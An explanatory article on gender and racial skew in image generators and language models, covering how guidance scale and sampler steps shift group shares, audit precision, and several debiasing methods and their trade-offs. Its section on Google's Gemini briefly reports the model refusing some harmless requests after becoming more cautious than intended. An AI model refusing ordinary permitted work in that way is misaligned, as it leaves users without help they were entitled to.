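The real captions follow this pattern, stating the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Average amplification fell from 12.57 points to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that stated a gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose the captions worded most like their prompts.

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and only 0.68 points remained. In the example, the 220 captions that state a gender would produce 200 images of women and the other 780 would produce 100, restoring the original 30%.

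Some of the amplification may be real, since 8.72 points of it remained after both corrections to the captions for prompts that asked for "a portrait photo". The study also left out occupations where the skew changed direction between the data and the output, and it could not separate the effect of CLIP, whose training data are not public.

A user who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, but the finding affects where developers should look for a remedy. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

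### Stereotypes in generated text

Language models inherit associations in a similar way. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood* cites a UNESCO report in which generated text linked women with "home", "family" and "children", and men with "business", "executives" and "careers".

Recommendation letters allow a more controlled test, because researchers can change the applicant's gender and keep everything else the same. *What's in a Name?* did this with 1,400 ChatGPT letters, using names from the 200 most popular male and female names in US history. Software then counted words in categories such as achievement and warmth.

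*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* used paired prompts to compare ChatGPT's letters for male and female applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. It found no significant gender difference in the length of the letters or in broad measures of their language. A review of human-written letters, however, had found that letters for women were often shorter when lengths differed. ChatGPT's letters did show smaller gender differences in pronouns, auxiliary verbs, and words about communication and helping others, but it is unclear whether anyone choosing between applicants would notice them.

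These results may not hold for other versions of ChatGPT. They suggest that a detailed request leaves less room for stereotypes than an open-ended one, because a letter has to follow the achievements in the prompt, while almost everything in a story about "a woman" can come from the model's prior.

### Whether skewed images affect viewers

Pictures seem to strengthen gender associations more than text does. In an experiment reported in *Online images amplify gender bias*, people searched online for images or text describing occupations, then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. Those who used images gave more gendered ratings. On a scale where negative numbers mean female, the average rating for "model" was −0.62 after images and −0.32 after text. The average difference across 54 occupations was much smaller, at 0.06. The experiment used ordinary online pictures,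 but there is no obvious reason why realistic generated ones would have less effect.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who interacted with biased algorithms became more biased in simple tasks involving perception and emotion. It also examines social judgements, using images from Stable Diffusion, which overrepresents white men in highly paid jobs.

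Seeing AI-generated faces can also affect how people judge real people. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 US adults to evaluate job applicants. Some participants saw profiles with AI-generated faces, while others saw ordinary or retouched photographs. All participants also evaluated the same 12 real candidates, with identical photographs and qualifications. Participants who saw the AI faces chose to interview these real candidates 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for those who saw ordinary photographs. They also rated the real candidates as slightly less trustworthy and less suitable for the job. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

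The researchers deliberately picked very attractive AI faces, which earlier raters had scored at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Typical generated faces might have less effect. The experiment covered only one job in a single session, and it did not test whether pictures that show mostly men as engineers make employers less likely to hire women.

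## How guidance and sampler settings change the skew

The same model can produce images with a different mix of people depending on its sampler settings. A user who raises the guidance scale to make images fit a prompt more closely may also change the share of women in them without knowing it. Changing the number of denoising steps can have a similar effect. An audit that tests only one combination of settings will miss both effects.

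### What the guidance scale does to group shares

The guidance term is the gradient of log p(y | x), so multiplying it by the guidance scale w corresponds to raising p(y | x) itself to the power w. If a sampler did exactly what this suggests, it would draw images from an idealised distribution:

guided p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ

At a guidance weight of w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and w = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Higher weights favour images that fit the prompt unusually well.

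Most image generators have no separate program to calculate p(y | x). They use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in 2021 and which Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, call the default mechanism for conditional generation. During training, developers occasionally replace the caption with an empty one, the null prompt (∅), so that one network learns to predict the noise both with and without a description. At each sampling step the program makes both predictions and combines them:

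ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, y) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes. At w = 1 the null predictions cancel, leaving the plain conditional prediction. At w = 4 the program moves four times as far in the same direction. Default settings are often higher. They are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for FLUX.2, a newer version of Flux, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*.

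The effect on two groups is easy to calculate if every image within a group fits the prompt equally well:

odds of A over B at scale w = [P(A) / P(B)] × [p(y | A) / p(y | B)]ʷ

Suppose that a model with no prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, and that "engineer" gives 70% men at w = 1. The second ratio is then 70/30, and

w = 2: (70/30)² ≈ 5.4, or 84% men
w = 4: (70/30)⁴ ≈ 29.6, or 97% men

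Guidance can also skew a result that starts out balanced. Suppose that the model produces 60% women with no prompt, and that "doctor" gives exactly half women at w = 1. The prompt has lowered the odds of a woman from 1.5 to 1, which is a factor of 2/3, and guidance applies that factor w times:

w = 4: 1.5 × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.30, or 23% women

Stronger guidance therefore increases a group's share if the group is more common with the prompt than without it, and reduces that share if the group is less common. Even a majority can shrink. If "doctor" had given 55% women at w = 1, the same calculation would give 40% at w = 4.

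### Why real samplers shift less than the formula

At the default scale of 7.5, the formula would raise the share of men from 70% to 99.8%. Real samplers generally shift it less, because the formula describes finished images while the sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the guided prediction at each noise level multiplies two noisy distributions, one with the prompt and one without. This does not give the same result as multiplying the clean distributions and then adding noise, so the guidance steps together do not produce the formula's distribution.

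Jiang and Ma worked out what a deterministic sampler, one that adds no fresh noise along the way, produces instead. It is the idealised distribution multiplied by a penalty:

exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · D)

Here D is the squared difference between the scores with and without the prompt, summed over the whole path from noise to image. The penalty is zero at w = 1, and its coefficient rises from 1 at w = 2 to 6 at w = 4. The theorem does not determine which group loses more from the penalty, since that depends on the paths.

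Under the idealised formula, the minority would shrink towards zero, but other work suggests why some of it tends to survive. In a deterministic sampler the starting noise fixes the final image, so guidance can change the gender of a person in a picture only by diverting the path from that noise to the image. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an early stage in which guidance pulls paths towards the average image for the prompt, at the expense of less common types. In the middle stage, some regions still lead to those less common types at any guidance scale.

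Pfrommer and colleagues model the images for a prompt as several clusters, and the images without a prompt as one broad cloud. In this model, guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster and also favours images close to a single central one, which the sampler would produce if its starting noise were zero. They prove that the concentration around this central image stays bounded at any guidance scale w. The strength of this effect depends on (w − 1) / 2w, which is 0 at w = 1 and 0.375 at w = 4 and never reaches 0.5.

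They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split almost evenly at a guidance scale of w = 1, for example between subjects facing left and right or between two flower colours. As the guidance scale rose, more of the images showed the version that matched the central image, but the other version still appeared. None of the examples they name is demographic, but the same mechanism could presumably tip an evenly split prompt towards one gender.

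The output can be far from the training data even when the shift is smaller than the formula predicts. In a two-dimensional example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), samples at w = 5 formed clusters that were too narrow, and some landed where there was very little original data.

### Changing the settings while keeping the model fixed

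Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, measured the effect of sampler settings by changing only how trained models generated images. They trained small models on deliberately skewed data. In one dataset, the background colour usually corresponded to the handwritten digit shown. In another, most of the young faces were female and most of the old ones male. They also prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

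They measured bias as the share of images that matched the stereotype. For images of digits, a program checked the background colour. For images of people, they used a vision-language model to check whether the person was male, and discarded images without a clear face.

The share rose with the guidance scale for both digits and faces. With low guidance and few steps, it fell below the dataset's skew, so one model could appear to reduce bias or amplify it depending on its settings. Roos and colleagues count w from 0, so their w = 3 is w = 4 here. Their result for faces is hard to interpret because they report the dataset's skew as 0.95 in the text and 0.995 in a figure caption. An output share of 0.97 would count as amplification if the skew is 0.95, but as reduction if it is 0.995.

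A side result with ten digits shows especially clearly that guidance does not always strengthen the stereotype. Digits 0 to 5 had pure colours such as red, green and blue, and strong guidance made these more common. Digits 6 to 8 had intermediate colours such as orange, which became too rare. Grey, the usual colour for 9, vanished. Roos and colleagues point out that the average of all the colours is grey and guidance pushes images away from the average. Women become rarer in the "doctor" example for the same reason, since they are more common without the prompt than with it.

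The share of men in images of a "lawyer" also rose with the number of steps, from 0.949 to 0.987, so women went from about 1 image in 20 to 1 in 77. Every setting had at least 673 usable images, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A standard score of image quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so beyond that point extra steps added skew with little visible benefit. Roos and colleagues do not say whether the skew in the generated images exceeds that in the training data, because captions and prompts use different wording.

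They suggest that large steps cause numerical errors early in sampling, which push some images towards rarer types, and that later steps repair the picture without reversing the change. Their other experiments support the idea that early steps matter. In the digit models, adding fresh noise during a middle window of sampling increased the bias, while adding it at the very start or near the end made almost no difference. An observer could guess many of the background colours while the image was still very noisy.

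The explanation is incomplete. In the small digit models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, but in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without fresh noise. Roos and colleagues suspect that fresh noise moves images from one path to another, and that most of them end up on a stereotyped path because there are more stereotyped paths.

Roos and colleagues argue that using a very large number of steps best shows what a model has learned, because this follows the model's equations most accurately. The default settings are more relevant for someone who wants to know what users see. Either way, an audit should report the guidance scale and the number of steps along with its result.

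### Splitting total bias into two parts

Kim and colleagues, who call their method StayFair, separate the part of the bias that changes with guidance from the part that does not. For any group,

total bias = (share at w − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. The reference scale for an ordinary model is w = 1. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a prompt gives 40% at w = 1 and 25% at w = 4. The model bias is then −10 points, the guidance bias is −15, and the total is −25.

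The two parts can also cancel each other out. If a prompt gives 60% women at w = 1 and 50% at w = 4, an audit at w = 4 would show no bias, although the share is wrong at most other settings. Kim and colleagues found occupations in which stronger guidance brought the gender split closer to equal.

The same problem affects models that developers have corrected at one guidance scale. In a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for gender balance, the share of women still varied by an average of 19.3 percentage points between scales.

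### When group ratios survive guidance

Kim and colleagues derive a condition under which guidance leaves the group ratio alone. Let f be the guidance function, which scores how well a noisy image fits the prompt. At scale w, guidance multiplies the weight of each image by fʷ, so

odds of A over B at scale w = unguided odds × (average of fʷ in A) / (average of fʷ in B)

The last ratio is 1 at every scale if f has the same distribution in both groups. The condition, called strong demographic parity, requires this at every noise level. Equal average scores are not enough. Suppose that every image in group A scores 0.5, while half the images in group B score 0.2 and half score 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, and equal numbers stay equal at w = 1. At w = 4,

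A: 0.5⁴ = 0.0625
B: (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴) / 2 = 0.2056

Group B now makes up 77% of the images, because high guidance boosts the few excellent matches much more than it suppresses the poor ones.

The proof covers the idealised distribution. Kim and colleagues extend it to an actual sampler only in a simplified case with bell-curve data, so the condition can guide the design of real image models but is not a guarantee.

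It is easiest to apply when the guidance comes from a separate classifier, since developers can train that classifier to give both groups similar scores. Kim and colleagues did so with a model of celebrity faces and measured how far the share of women moved between w = 0 and w = 13. The range fell from 20.6 points to 3.5 for "smiling" and from 39.2 to 12.4 for "blond hair", where the groups differ much more.

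They also trained a model on red and green digits and guided it with two classifiers, one of them trained on data with the colours reversed. The model amplified the colour skew in opposite directions depending on the classifier. This is good evidence that the guidance function sets the direction of the shift, whatever the model's own skew.

### Adjusting the null prompt

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain, so StayFair changes the null prompt instead. A text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that the image network reads. StayFair shifts the embedding of the null prompt along the direction d that leads from "female" to "male":

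E(new null prompt) = E(∅) + α · d

The size of the shift, α, differs for each prompt. When w is above 1, guidance subtracts part of the null prediction, so making that prediction more male pushes the pictures towards women. To find α, the researchers try several values and keep the one that gives the steadiest share of women from the lowest scale to the highest. The model's parameters do not change.

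The test covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with 100 images per setting for each of three random seeds. On FLUX.2, the average gap between the highest and lowest share of women fell from 15.9 points to 8.4. Standard scores for image quality and fit to the prompt hardly changed.

Chance may account for some of the remaining 8.4 points. If the true share were 50% at all five scales, independent samples of 100 images would still produce a gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest. The chance gap is smaller for occupations whose true share is far from 50%, and smaller still if the researchers reused the same starting noise at every scale. But chance widens the measured gap both before and after the change, so the raw figures may understate the fraction of the real drift that StayFair removes.

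Much of the total bias remains with StayFair. At the worst guidance scale for each occupation, the share of women in FLUX.2's images was on average 44.3 percentage points from an equal split with ordinary guidance and 36.0 points with StayFair. A 36-point gap means that 86% of the people are of one gender. StayFair steadies the share as the scale changes, but it does not aim to correct the model bias.

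The search for α is also slow, because it requires many images for every prompt. A quicker version generates ten test images and looks up a value that worked for similar prompts, though a wrong value can make the bias worse. On Stable Diffusion 3, for prompts missing from its table, the quicker version reduced the range from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8.

CLIP labelled the gender of each person, and the researchers dropped images where it was less than 70% confident. If strong guidance makes faces more stereotypically male or female, the number of dropped images would change with the guidance scale, which could distort the comparison.

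The racial mix was harder to stabilise. Across four groups on Stable Diffusion 3, the range fell only from 20.2 to 16.0 points. Ordinary guidance increased the majority's share for "author" but reduced it for "singer" and "scientist", so guidance does not always favour the majority.

### Why male majorities grow more

Girrbach and colleagues found that image models exaggerate male majorities in the workforce more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues examined whether guidance contributes to this by comparing outputs at low and high guidance scales with US workforce figures for 25 occupations. They used four differently worded prompts for each occupation.

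| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for mostly male jobs where guidance raised the share of men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Prompts for mostly female jobs where guidance raised the share of women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise in the share of men, where it rose | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average rise in the share of women, where it rose | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

They propose that this happens because both models lean female when they have no prompt. Guidance would then move an occupation towards men unless its share of women is already higher than the model's share without a prompt, as in the "doctor" example. The data fit this account. The shift changed direction at about 63% women on FLUX.2 and about 61% on Stable Diffusion 3. An occupation with 55% women at the lowest guidance scale would therefore tend to show fewer women as guidance increased.

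The researchers tested the explanation by shifting the null prompt towards men. The turning points moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the turning point fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2, so more than half of the FLUX.2 difference must have some other cause.

The models lean female without a prompt even though web pictures contain more men, and the reason is unclear. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the data or the training. If so, an attempt to include more women may have backfired at the guidance scales people use. Neither company has published its training data, so outsiders cannot check this. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 has its turning point on the male side, which fits its use of LAION images.

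### Auditing a model at many scales

Testing several guidance scales multiplies the cost of an audit, because every combination of prompt, scale and starting noise needs a complete image. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a formula for how precise such an audit is. With K scales and N images at each, the estimate of the worst gap from the target is within

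√[ln(2K / α) / (2N)]

of the true value with probability 1 − α. (This α is the accepted chance of error and has nothing to do with the shift in StayFair.) For 5 scales, 500 images each and 95% confidence, the margin is

√[ln(10 / 0.05) / 1,000] ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points either way. A single share from 500 images has a margin of about 4 points under the usual formula. The new margin is wider because it has to hold at all five scales at once and assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Halving it would take four times as many images.

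With a tolerance of 10 points, a model passes their audit if the whole interval around its measured gap is at or below 10, fails if the whole interval is above 10, and otherwise gets no verdict. With a margin of 7.3 points, a model passes only if its measured gap is 2.7 points or less, and fails only if the gap is more than 17.3.

To reduce computing time, Rahman and colleagues train a small surrogate model that doesn't generate images. They run Stable Diffusion 1.5 in full, decode the unfinished image at each of its 50 steps, and use CLIP to score how masculine the person looks. The surrogate learns how this score changes from step to step at different guidance scales, and can then simulate new runs using the scores alone. A simulated run takes 0.26 seconds, 19.4 times faster than the 5.04 seconds needed for a real image. The 2,500 images in the example would take about three and a half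 hours to generate, and the same number of simulated runs would take about 11 minutes.

That comparison leaves out the 7,600 full runs per prompt that the researchers generated to train and test the surrogate, about three times as many as the direct audit in the example needs. The method therefore saves time only when an auditor wants far more scales or samples for the same prompt.

The surrogate also makes errors that the margin does not cover. Rahman and colleagues compared its scores with real ones for three prompts at eight scales that were not in its training data. In 18 of the 24 cases, the difference was no larger than they would expect from resampling the real scores. In the worst case, "scientist" at w = 20, the distance between the two sets of scores was 0.093, so the average could be off by as much as 9 points, compared with a margin of about 5 points in their own audit. CLIP's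 mistakes in classifying gender are a further source of error.

They used the surrogate to audit Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, at 90% confidence with a 10-point tolerance. The table gives the interval for the worst gap from an even score.

| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | With StayFair | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 36.7 to 46.8 points | 16.2 to 26.3 points | Violation |
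| Librarian | 40.5 to 50.6 points | 33.8 to 43.9 points | Violation |
| Scientist | 6.8 to 16.8 points | 4.1 to 14.2 points | Inconclusive |

The surrogate's errors probably wouldn't change the verdicts for "lawyer" and "librarian", because even the lowest interval, for "lawyer" with StayFair, starts 6 points above the tolerance, and the surrogate was fairly accurate for that prompt. For "scientist", an auditor would need more samples and a more accurate surrogate, or real images.

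## Methods for correcting bias in generated images

To remove the bias that StayFair leaves in place, developers need a target, such as women in half of the images, and a way to steer the outputs towards it. They can steer the outputs during sampling, change the model's weights, or change its input text.

### Steering images during sampling

One option is to flip a coin for each image. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, add an extra guidance term to the usual one. If ε̂ is the ordinary guided noise prediction, the corrected prediction is, in simplified form,

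ε̂ + r · s · [ε(xₜ, "female person") − ε(xₜ, "male person")]

Here s sets the strength of the correction, and r is randomly +1 or −1, so the correction pushes about half the images towards each gender. Weighting the random choice gives other proportions, such as 70 to 30. The method needs no training, but the model has to make extra noise predictions at every step. To work automatically, the method also needs a lookup table of prompts to correct, so it only fixes biases someone has already noticed.

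The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. The median share of women moved to within 4 percentage points of half, both for jobs that leaned male and for jobs that leaned female. Some jobs stayed further away. "Dishwasher" was especially difficult, apparently because many of the matching training pictures show the kitchen appliance.

Choosing each face's target gender by coin flip ignores what the face already looks like, which can distort the image. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) sorted generated faces by how confidently a classifier labelled them female, then guided them all towards male. Ambiguous faces changed cleanly, but clearly female ones came out distorted. The classifier is unreliable until some of the noise has gone, and by then some facial features have already formed.

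Their alternative applies the target to a whole batch of images. At each step, a small predictor uses the image network's internal features to estimate the probability that each picture belongs to each group. The program averages these probabilities over the batch, compares the average with the target, and adjusts the features to bring the two closer. Faces near the boundary between groups change most, because a small adjustment is enough to move them across.

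For two groups, the researchers' measure of unfairness is √2 times the distance between a group's share and one half. On a model of celebrity faces, the measure for gender fell from 0.178 to 0.049, or from a split of roughly 63:37 to 53:47. Guiding each face separately reduced it only to 0.113, or about 58:42.

The predictor needs labelled examples, about 2,000 for the face model. The method works best with many images at once, scoring 0.046 with batches of 100 and 0.108 with batches of two (lower is better). It is poorly suited to generating a single picture, because a target of one half would push that face towards looking ambiguous.

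### Changing the model's weights

Fine-tuning moves the extra computation from sampling to training. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) generate a batch of images, classify the faces, and work out the smallest set of changes that would meet a target proportion. Suppose four faces have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 of being female, and the target is half women. The smallest change is to make only the third face female. Training then adjusts the model's weights towards making that change, with penalties for altering the rest of the picture or making faces unrealistic.

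The adjustment has to pass back through about 20 sampling steps, and the ordinary gradient becomes so large and erratic that the model learns nothing. Dropping the gradient terms that link one step to another solved this problem.

The model was trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 percentage points to 23. Training took about 48 hours on eight A100 data-centre graphics processors, but the finished model needs no extra computation for each image. A much smaller change, learning five artificial words to place before every prompt, reduced the gap to 24 points.

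It is also possible to edit the weights without any training loop. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method known as UCE. It changes the matrices that convert the words of a prompt into signals for the image network. If W₀ is one of the original matrices, UCE looks for a new matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W c − W₀ c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

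The first sum makes each word c behave like a guide c*, such as "doctor" shifted slightly towards "woman". The second keeps the behaviour of other chosen words p unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that such problems have a direct solution, so a computer can calculate W without repeated training. *Empty SPACE* (2026) adds that UCE includes another term that helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the solution exists.

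Gandikota and colleagues used a single edit to correct bias in images of 35 professions and remove 100 artistic styles. The correction was weak in Shen and colleagues' test, where UCE reduced the gender gap only from 67 points to 59, though its pictures stayed closer to the originals than those of the fine-tuned model. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), direct edits also vary in how well they avoid harming unrelated features.

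### Adjusting the prompt's embedding for each image

Text Embedding Steering, published in July 2026, changes the prompt's embedding and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) first make a quick preview of each image. CLIP ranks the previews by apparent gender, and the program assigns half to each gender, so most images keep the gender shown in their preview.

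During the early part of sampling, the program estimates the finished picture, x̂₀, and adds a small change Δe to the prompt's embedding to reduce

λ₁ · (mismatch with the assigned group) + λ₂ · (mismatch with the original prompt) + γ · ‖Δe‖²

CLIP measures both mismatches. The last term keeps the change small. In the researchers' tests, a single early adjustment barely improved gender balance, so the program updates the embedding repeatedly between about 10% and 50% of the way through sampling.

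They compared the method with many others on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using six professions. In this selection of their results, 0 means that all groups appeared equally often.

| Method | Main cost | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fair Diffusion | Extra predictions at each step | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| UCE | One direct calculation | 0.78 | 0.44 |
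| Batch guidance | Labels and a trained predictor | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Fairness fine-tuning | Days of training | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Text Embedding Steering | About 12 times the sampling time | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Text Embedding Steering gave the most balanced results, but it took 37 seconds per image instead of 3 and used nearly three times as much memory. That would be acceptable for a few illustrations but expensive for a service producing millions of images.

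The ranking of the older methods is less certain. Fair Diffusion made gender balance slightly worse here, but when Parihar and colleagues tested it on "doctor", it reduced their bias measure from 0.355 to 0.035. Differences in prompts and settings probably explain much of the gap.

A test with differently worded prompts has a more serious problem. Kim, Kim and Baik report that the gender imbalance fell from 0.73 to 0.19 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but all six baseline figures are identical to those they give for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original wording. Someone seems to have copied the wrong baseline, so the test cannot show how much the method improved balance or whether it harmed image quality.

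### Describing the group in a sentence

Most correction methods need a classifier or labelled pictures for each attribute. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, October 2026) needs only sentences, such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses". It embeds both sentences with an encoder similar to CLIP and subtracts one embedding from the other to get a direction that separates the groups.

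The encoder works on clean pictures, so the researchers train a small adapter that uses the image network's internal features to predict how the encoder would represent the finished picture. Each generator needs one adapter, which works for any attribute. At every step, the program scores every image in the batch along the chosen direction and assigns the images to groups to maximize the total score. With six faces and a target of half men, it pushes the three most male-looking faces towards "man" and the others towards "woman".

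On celebrity faces, this reduced the unfairness measure from 0.257 to 0.008 for gender and from 0.606 to 0.008 for race. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were weaker, but they were more even across attributes than those of other methods.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Batch guidance | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| Fairness fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
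| DiffLens, which edits internal features found with labelled data | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

The researchers took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers and used a single random seed for their own, so small differences mean little. The method is most useful for unlabelled attributes. The researchers used it to steer the face model towards red hair, which its dataset does not label. However, it cannot easily create images that the generator rarely produces, such as those of male nurses. The steering is also useful only within a narrow range of strengths, which the researchers found by trying many values. A user would need some way of measuring the results to find that range.

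### Correction through the prompt

Anyone can try to correct bias by rewording the prompt. One published method adds a sentence saying that people of any gender can be lawyers. When Shen and colleagues tested it, the gender gap fell only from 67 points to 56.

Many newer generators use a language model, guided by a hidden system prompt, to interpret the user's prompt. This gives developers another place to intervene. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight image models on 1,024 prompts based on occupations. The four that used a language model followed prompts more closely, but their images were more skewed on average.

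The two kinds of model differ less than this may suggest. On a scale from 0 (an even spread across groups) to 1 (everyone in one group), one automated judge scored four models without a language model between 0.81 and 0.84, and two models with a language model at about 0.86 and 0.87. When GPT-4o judged the images instead, one of the models without a language model scored higher than one of those with it. The scale is also easy to misread because the study lists three gender categories. If the score compares images with an equal split among all three, a perfect balance of men and women would still score 0.5.

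Removing system prompts weakened the associations between neutral job titles and gender in the embeddings, which is evidence that the prompts can introduce assumptions about gender. But the images hardly changed, as the average bias score fell only from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5, two of the models that use a language model. Most of the bias in the images must therefore come from elsewhere.

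The proposed remedy, FairPro, has the language model identify which stereotypes a request might trigger, then write a new system prompt for that request. The new prompt should preserve anything the user specified and vary the rest. For "a male art teacher", the person stays male but may differ in ethnicity. FairPro lowered the scores modestly, to 0.844 and 0.790, and added only about 1.6 seconds per image.

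On simple job prompts, a fixed instruction to be fair produced more bias than no correction, raising the bias score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5. Developers who add a general sentence about diversity should therefore check that it helps.

### What went wrong with Gemini

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it added diversity to images where it made no sense. When asked for German soldiers from 1943, it produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It also showed America's founding fathers as people of several races. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

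Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post the next day. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since users around the world might want that when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog, but the tuning did not account for prompts for which a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, initially for paying users.

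Bayes' rule helps explain the first error. The description "German soldier in 1943" fits a picture of a white man far better than one of an Asian woman, so the correct posterior is heavily skewed towards white men. Pushing the images towards fixed shares of each group removes this legitimate evidence along with any bias. The prompt for football players contains much less evidence about who should appear.

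FairPro's rule of varying whatever the user leaves unspecified might not prevent the same mistake, because the prompt "a German soldier in 1943" does not state a race. The language model would have to recognise that the date and army imply one. Park and colleagues' benchmark consists of variations on job titles, so it does not test this.

### Choosing the target

Most of these methods can be set to target any proportions, but they don't determine which proportions are right. *FairGen* (2025) treats that question as out of scope because the answer may depend on the use.

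Equal shares make most sense when a prompt gives almost no detail about the person. If the prompt is just "a doctor", there is little reason to repeat past exclusions, especially as pictures can strengthen people's associations between jobs and gender. Equal shares can also help when developers train other software on generated pictures. When Parihar and colleagues added generated images to balance a skewed training set, a race classifier's accuracy on Black women rose from 76% to 91%, while its accuracy on white women fell by less than 2 percentage points.

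Giving each racial group an equal share of the images fails in cases like the German soldiers. The shares also depend on how people are grouped. Shen and colleagues used four racial groups and placed white, Middle Eastern and Latino people in one of them, with a combined target of 25%. If they had kept their seven original categories separate, the combined target for those people would have been 3/7, or about 43%.

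Matching each group's real-world share suits images meant to describe the world, such as an illustration for a report on who runs American hospitals. It works badly for "a future president of the United States", because every president so far has been a man and the historical share would exclude women. Friedrich and colleagues point out that an advertiser may even want to over-represent a group for a time, for example to encourage people to enter a profession where few others look like them.

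A developer who aims to show each group as often as it appears in the training data makes no political choice about who should appear, and auditors can test whether the model has added any skew. When restoring damaged photographs, the aim is to reflect what the evidence supports, so matching well-chosen data is close to fair. But web pictures reflect who gets photographed and how people caption the images. A model that matched LAION-400M for "a suspect" would reproduce the dataset's link between Middle Eastern people and crime.

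A request for "a female surgeon" needs no correction, because the user knows what the picture is for and has specified the gender. Simply following requests would be simpler than correcting bias, but the service would still need a default for prompts such as "a surgeon", which leave gender open. Some requests are also harmful. For example, a propagandist might ask for "a crowd of criminals" from one ethnic group. d'Audiffret and colleagues warn that a mechanism able to set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

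No single target works for all these prompts. The most defensible approach is probably to follow the user's request within the service's rules against abuse, then respect facts implied by the context, and use a chosen default only for what remains open. Equal shares are a reasonable default for generic jobs if the company discloses the choice and lets users change it. Respecting implied facts is the hardest step to automate, and Gemini got that step wrong.

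### Side effects and neglected combinations

Correcting bias in one attribute can change other parts of an image. In Debias Anything, steering generation towards fairness made faces sharper but turned them all towards the camera, so the researchers added a second adjustment to restore variety. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the image network instead of the part that reads text, skin texture sometimes deteriorated. Training also led the network to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender but people would see as the other. A good classifier score is therefore weak evidence of success when training used a similar classifier, and someone should also look at the images.

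Correcting bias may also change backgrounds and composition, though Friedrich and colleagues report only minor changes outside the face. Images from Shen and colleagues' model scored 0.70 for similarity to the originals after correction for gender and 0.58 after correction for both gender and race, where 1 means identical. This measure covers the whole image, so part of the drop comes from faces that had to change.

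Correcting bias in one attribute can also worsen bias in another. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model for racial balance alone, the gender gap grew from 67 points to 74. When they balanced gender and race together, the share of older people fell from 20% to 15%. Specifying an attribute in the prompt can have a similar effect. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although the prompt mentioned neither race nor hair.

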